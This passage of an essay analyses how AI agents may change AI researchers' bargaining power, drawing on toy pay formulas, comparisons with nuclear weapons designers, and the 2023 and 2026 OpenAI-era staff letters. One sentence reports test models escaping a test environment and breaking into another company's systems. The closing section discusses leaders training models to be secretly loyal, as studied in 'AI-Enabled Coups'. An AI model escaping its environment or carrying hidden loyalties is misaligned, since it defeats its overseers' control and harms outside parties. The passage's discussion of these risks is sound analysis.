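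Belfield expected researchers' bargaining power to weaken if universities trained many more of them, or if companies did less research and more routine implementation. The estimates of supply he used, which ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, counted only people. An agent that can do a researcher's routine work adds to the supply without anyone spending four to six years on a doctorate, and it may also let a company run on the skeleton crew that he thought impossible.

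### Why leverage could fall for some staff and rise for others

AI researchers may lose leverage if they become quicker to replace. A company loses much less when an engineer leaves if an agent can do most of the work the next day. The agent works on the company's computers under the company's instructions, and it will not resign in protest or accept a rival's offer.

Suppose a company loses 1 unit of value for each month it goes without an engineer, a replacement takes 12 months, and the engineer could earn 4 units elsewhere. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the engineer's pay is 4 + ½(12 − 4) = 8. If AI agents cut the replacement time to 6 months, pay falls to 4 + ½(6 − 4) = 5. But rival companies have AI agents too, so they will probably offer the engineer less. If their offer drops to 2, pay falls to 2 + ½(6 − 2) = 4, half the original 8.

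Agents also make joint threats harder. In the earlier example of a project that needed eight of its ten specialists, any three could stop it. If agents can do the work of two specialists, stopping it would take five.

The opposite argument is that as the rest of the research speeds up, the company loses more each month it lacks someone to do the work the agents cannot, such as choosing experiments and approving results.

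If a research leader's absence loses the company 2 a month and the leader takes 18 months to replace, the total loss, L, is 36. If the leader could get 8 elsewhere, pay is 8 + ½(36 − 8) = 22. If agents then double the speed of everything the leader directs, a month's absence loses 4 and L rises to 72. If rivals have sped up as well, the leader's outside offer might also double, to 16, and pay would rise to 16 + ½(72 − 16) = 44.

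| | Loss per month | Months to replace | Outside option | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, before agents | 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Engineer, with agents | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Research leader, before agents | 2 | 18 | 8 | 22 |
| Research leader, with agents | 4 | 18 | 16 | 44 |
| Research leader, once agents learn to judge | 4 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

Both changes can happen in the same company in the same year. In a team of 20 such engineers and two leaders, total pay falls from 204 to 168 even though the leaders' pay doubles. People reading about star researchers would think AI staff had more bargaining power than ever, although most of the team had lost half of theirs.

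The leaders' advantage may not last. The last row of the table shows what happens if agents learn enough judgement to cut the replacement time to three months. The leader's pay falls to 10, less than half of what it was before there were any agents. The company has a strong reason to develop such agents, because its dependence on the research leader now costs it more than its dependence on anyone else. It could also promote some of the engineers whose jobs had become less secure. Having several candidates for the post would weaken the leader's position even if the agents learned nothing.

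The supply of candidates to replace research leaders depends on hiring beginners. An AI company that gives its routine work to AI agents and hires few beginners could end up with the same gap in experience as the weapons laboratories. Its current leaders would become harder to replace every year, until agents could do their work too.

The case for falling leverage also depends on a company being able to keep using its agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). A company that had to restrict its agents for safety reasons would need its engineers again at short notice, and they could ask for good terms if it had not already let them go.

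### The position of weapons designers

AI researchers have far better outside options than weapons designers did because several companies want to hire them at once, and this largely explains why they earn so much more. Weapons designers could not use one employer's offer to bargain with another. Livermore gave American designers a second laboratory, but the same government paid for both.

New problems also strengthen AI researchers' bargaining position at present. After 1992, nuclear weapons designers maintained existing weapons, and most surprises came from ageing parts. Researchers at the AI frontier keep meeting new problems and acquiring know-how that nobody has recorded. But their know-how also becomes obsolete quickly. An AI researcher who left for two years might return to find that colleagues had abandoned the methods he or she knew best. A designer who left Los Alamos for that long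 could return to much the same weapons.

Testing probably gives employers more bargaining power in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. Outsiders had to trust the weapons designers' interpretation of a nuclear test, but an AI company can try a newcomer's idea in a small experiment and compare the score with that of the person who left. The company quickly learns whether a replacement is good enough, at least for work that small experiments can measure. Full-size training runs are still rare, so the people who know what can go wrong in them have bargaining power closer to that of the weapons designers.

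Weapons designers and AI researchers both depend on equipment they don't own. Designers needed the government's plutonium and its test site, and AI researchers need very large numbers of processors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to Schneier and Sanders, who expected the figure to reach $650 billion in 2026. Few researchers who resign can raise enough money to continue their work on their own, so their best alternative is usually another company with a great deal of computing power. The Chicago study found that the highest pay was concentrated in such companies.

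A researcher's outside option therefore depends on a handful of firms continuing to compete. If those firms merged, ran short of money or agreed to slow down, researchers could lose much of their bargaining power without any change in what they know.

### How companies and staff manage departures

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a rival. Companies can still sue over trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to extract confidential information from job candidates. Such lawsuits protect secrets better than tacit knowledge, because former employees may have to keep a product plan confidential, but no court can make them forget how to tell a promising experiment from a poor one.

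Confidentiality agreements also limit what people can say after they leave. Belfield thought these agreements weakened staff by making it harder to take complaints to the public. In 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies asked their employers to protect people who raise concerns and to drop agreements that stop them from doing so, as Engadget reported. A researcher who is easy to replace might still have some influence by speaking out, but only if their contract allows it.

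Companies also pay people to stay. Stock usually vests, or becomes the employee's property, only after a period of work, so anyone who leaves early loses some of it. OpenAI used to require at least six months' employment before any stock vested, but it told staff in late 2025 that it would end this rule, according to Jin and Rattner. The change makes the company more attractive to recruits but also makes it easier for them to leave, so OpenAI apparently worried more about losing candidates than about losing new employees.

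*Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that investors are rewriting the terms of their investments to deal with sudden departures. Large companies have also hired the leading staff of start-ups as a group, without buying the start-ups, and these teams bring their transactional knowledge with them.

A company can also protect itself by employing more people than the work requires. In Stole and Zwiebel's model, spare employees reduce what everyone else can demand. At OpenAI's average stock compensation, ten spare employees would receive $15 million a year in stock alone, and leading researchers would cost far more. An AI agent that can cover for an absent engineer would probably cost much less.

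Schneier and Sanders think companies would do better to build strong institutions than to bid for stars, because good institutions keep working well after any one person leaves. They are writing about how to run science and want universities to stay out of the salary race, so they have no special evidence on AI companies. But Axios also reports that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, which suggests that companies would achieve more by spending some of their money for stars on keeping teams together and recording their work.

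Researchers could try to protect themselves by writing down as little as possible, as the maintenance workers did in the tobacco factories Crozier studied. This is harder for researchers who work with AI agents. A mechanic lost nothing by hiding the repair instructions, but a researcher who won't tell an agent how to judge an experiment has to do the judging alone, and will soon look slow beside colleagues who explain everything. Each researcher therefore has a reason to write the instructions, even if researchers as a group would have more bargaining power if nobody did.

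### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the directors to resign, the company to appoint new independent directors, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently", as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

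With 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff threatening to leave, the board could have persuaded several hundred to stay and still have lost a large part of the company. Mira Murati, who was briefly chief executive that weekend, later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

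The signatories also seemed to have an excellent alternative. Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one and, PBS notes, already had rights to OpenAI's current technology. The staff could therefore hope to continue their work with Microsoft's computers. The British veterans of Los Alamos had no such alternative when they went home without their papers. Some senior staff had already shown they were serious by resigning, including Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two leaders of the work on GPT-4, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

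At first the board was willing to test whether the staff would really leave, but it gave way within days. Altman returned, and OpenAI announced a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, one of the people the staff had suggested. The staff did not get everything they wanted, since Adam D'Angelo, a director when the board dismissed Altman, kept his seat.

The OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may have been weaker than it looked. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called it "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech reports that most of the staff did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and according to Fortune (2023), the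 sale was almost certain to fall through unless he returned. In the formula, their real outside option was lower than the one they claimed. But the board had to decide without knowing this, and a mistake could have destroyed the company.

Investors wanted the same result as the staff. Some were considering legal action against the board, and Microsoft said it would support Altman wherever he worked. Nobody can separate the letter's effect from the effect of this pressure. The episode is good evidence that AI staff can decide who runs their company when its investors agree with them, but poor evidence that they could make the company give up a profitable product.

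### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of rival companies signed a very different letter in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace this research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200.

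The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the means to slow down if they later needed to. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not asking for an immediate slowdown. They also did not threaten to withhold anything. The letter's wording let people sign even if they disagreed about much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking.

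Many of them were also managers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea, and Altman said that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Meta declined to comment. With so many employers on the same side as their staff, it is hard to call this bargaining between them.

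Belfield's other explanation of AI activism fits the letter better. He describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who influence policy because officials respect their knowledge and find it useful. He argues that such groups have the most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach policymakers, and when they agree among themselves. The signatories met these conditions fairly well, as did the atomic scientists of 1945, who also persuaded politicians without going on strike.

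Competition between the companies explains why the signatories turned to the government. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described growing agreement that a slowdown might be necessary and that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. If the staff of one company refused to work on automated research, its rivals would continue and might hire some of those who refused. The outside options that help researchers get higher pay make a refusal at a single company less effective.

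A joint refusal across the industry would avoid this problem, but the letter does not show that staff could organise one. OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees in 2025. Even if all 1,171 people on one version of the list had worked there, they would have been less than a third of its staff, compared with 97 per cent in 2023. Signing a request that the chief executive supports also takes much less courage than walking out. But some signatories would be among the hardest people to replace, so a refusal by a few dozen of them might do harm out of proportion to their number.

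The letter had no visible effect on the speed of research in the following months. METR's data from Anthropic, which run to late October, show continuing rapid acceleration. The signatories had asked for tools, not a pause, so this isn't a failure on the letter's own terms. If governments develop and use those tools, companies may have less reason to outbid one another for researchers, and the signatories would have helped reduce their own bargaining power.

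### When leaders need fewer people

Staff who can refuse to cooperate also limit what their employer can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about the most extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a country. In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers, officials and others to carry out orders, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, the group needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

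The same reasoning applies inside an AI company. Davidson and colleagues worry that its leaders might train models to be secretly loyal to them, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use. At present, many employees would have to help or fail to notice, and any of them could object, resign or tell an outsider. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people can refuse. A research leader's pay may double in the meantime, but that does not make up for the loss of other people who could refuse, because the company's leaders have to win over only that one person.

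This is an argument about what could happen, and nobody has evidence that an AI company has tried it. Employees also don't always use their power to restrain their leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed. But the threat could work only if many of them joined it, and that need for broad agreement would still make it difficult for a few people to carry out a plan that most of their colleagues found abhorrent.

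Developers could replace some of this protection by training agents to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. An agent that refuses reliably might be a better safeguard than an employee with a mortgage and a lot of unvested stock. But the company that trains the agent can also retrain it. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. Those auditors would need access to models and training records that few outsiders have today.
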